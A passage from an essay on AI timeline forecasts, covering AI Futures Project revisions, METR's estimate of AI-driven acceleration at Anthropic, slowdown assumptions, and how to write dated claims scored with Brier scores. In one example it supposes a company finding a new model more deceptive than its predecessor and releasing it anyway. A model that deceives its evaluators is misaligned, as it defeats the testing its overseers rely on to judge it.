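The AI Futures Project has also kept revising its forecasts of when AI will reach milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April 2026, the project noted that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, which was one reason Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028. That month the Observer (2026), writing for business readers, still reported that the authors expected AGI between 2029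 and 2032. In August the medians for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

The biggest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

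Their main evidence was about one company, Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models, had investigated it from the inside and estimated that it was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

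Using data on how OpenAI uses AI for its own work, Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the length of task its AIs could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027*. So OpenBrain's real counterpart is ahead of the story if it is Anthropic but behind if it is OpenAI. This comparison is rough because METR and Naam measured different things, and Naam says he used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released as much detail.

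Other critics accept METR's finding but doubt the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, and that its results provide no evidence about whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that developing one will take longer if the companies or governments act together to slow development.

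Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is an assumption about choices by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the White House and perhaps Beijing. Suppose that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 5% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 44%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give different answers, "probably in 2027" and "probably not", if one assumes no slowdown and the other allows for one.

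The team was vague about this condition until August. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for political delays, but it now says that it hadn't thought much about them and that some members were assuming there would be none. Its earlier forecasts are therefore hard to score against events, because nobody can be sure which question each member was answering. The team now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. That is reasonable, provided that somebody else forecasts the slowdowns.

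Whether one company's pause counts as a slowdown depends on the size of its lead. If the leading company stops for a year and its nearest rival is a month behind, the rival takes over and the frontier is delayed by about a month. If the rival is nine months behind, the delay could be nine months. A single company could therefore break the forecast's condition more easily in the world of *AI 2027*, which has a clear leader, than in the much closer race of 2026.

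Lifland and colleagues also want the condition to fail. They urge an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to align such an AI. If they persuade people, nobody will be able to check the forecast. If companies slow down only a little and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast's defenders and critics will argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial". The team could avoid that argument by saying in advance what would qualify, such as a government order or a public commitment that cuts the leading companies' training runs by half for at least three months.

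### Writing a claim that someone can score

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have made dated claims about actors too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. One of the essay's claims is that the US government will launch a formal AGI project "by 27/28", which the scorecard marks as open because the deadline hasn't passed. The claim is better than most about actors because it names the actor, the action and roughly the date. But 2027 and 2028 are a year apart, and people could disagree about whether a large defence contract with one company is a "formal AGI project". The scorecard also doesn't record a probability for it.

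The scenario's own line about rivals being 3–9 months behind OpenBrain could become something like this:

> There is a 30% probability that on June 30, 2027, the American developer with the best released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be at least 90 days ahead of the next American developer.

Using an index to identify the leader means nobody has to decide afterwards which company counts as OpenBrain. The author has to choose the index beforehand, because indexes can rank models differently. Mowshowitz noted in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index but three points behind on Artificial Analysis's. The author should also say that a tie means nobody leads, and that the scores are those on the website on June 30, since both organisations revise their indexes.

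The 90-day threshold requires a way to measure the lead. One way is to take the runner-up's best score and find when the leader first released a model that scored at least as high. If the runner-up's best model scores 158 and the leader first reached 158 on March 20, the leader is 102 days ahead on June 30 and the claim is true.

To score a scenario's claim that one company leads in unreleased models, outsiders would need someone with access to those models, as METR had at Anthropic. Even then, parts of the answer may stay secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold back its progress. If METR did the same work at two rival companies on the same date, it could settle which one was ahead internally without publishing either company's secrets.

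Scoring motives takes one more step, because nobody can observe what a company wants. An author can write down what the company would do if it had a given motive and what it would do otherwise. *AI 2027* assumes that a leader whose rival is close won't stop for a warning sign. A scorable version would be that if a leading American company discloses before the end of 2027 that its own tests found a new model more deceptive than the last, there is a 40% chance it will still release that model within 60 days. If no company discloses such a result, the claim gets no score. The author would therefore learn only about companies willing to disclose bad results.

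### A Brier score for two claims about the lead

Suppose two forecasters had estimated in advance the probability that the leading American company would be at least three months ahead of the next one on December 31, 2025. One expected a clear leader, as in *AI 2027*, and said 80%. The other expected a close race and said 30%. Both numbers are invented, since *AI 2027* gives no probability for its lead.

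The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the lead is that long, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it isn't.

| Forecast | Score if the lead is at least 3 months | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clear leader, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
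| Close race, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| No idea, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead to be 0–2 months, so the forecaster who expected a close race wins, scoring 0.09 against 0.64. It would be unfair to give *AI 2027* the 0.64, though, because *AI 2027* may have used a lead of 3–9 months as the most likely range while giving it only a 40% chance, which would score 0.16. Readers can't tell the probability from the story alone, so authors who want credit for their judgement about actors have to state it.

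Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of a long lead is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If the same person says 100% to make the story sound bolder, the expected score rises to 0.3, which is worse.

The result of one question is still weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance of a long lead were 30%, the forecaster who said 80% would still beat the better one 30% of the time. Asking again every quarter for three years would give 12 results, but a company that leads in March often leads in June, so they would contain less information than the results of 12 independent questions. Authors could add questions about different actors, such as whether Beijing merges its AI companies, whether Washington takes over an American one, or whether a leading company stops using a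 model internally after a warning.
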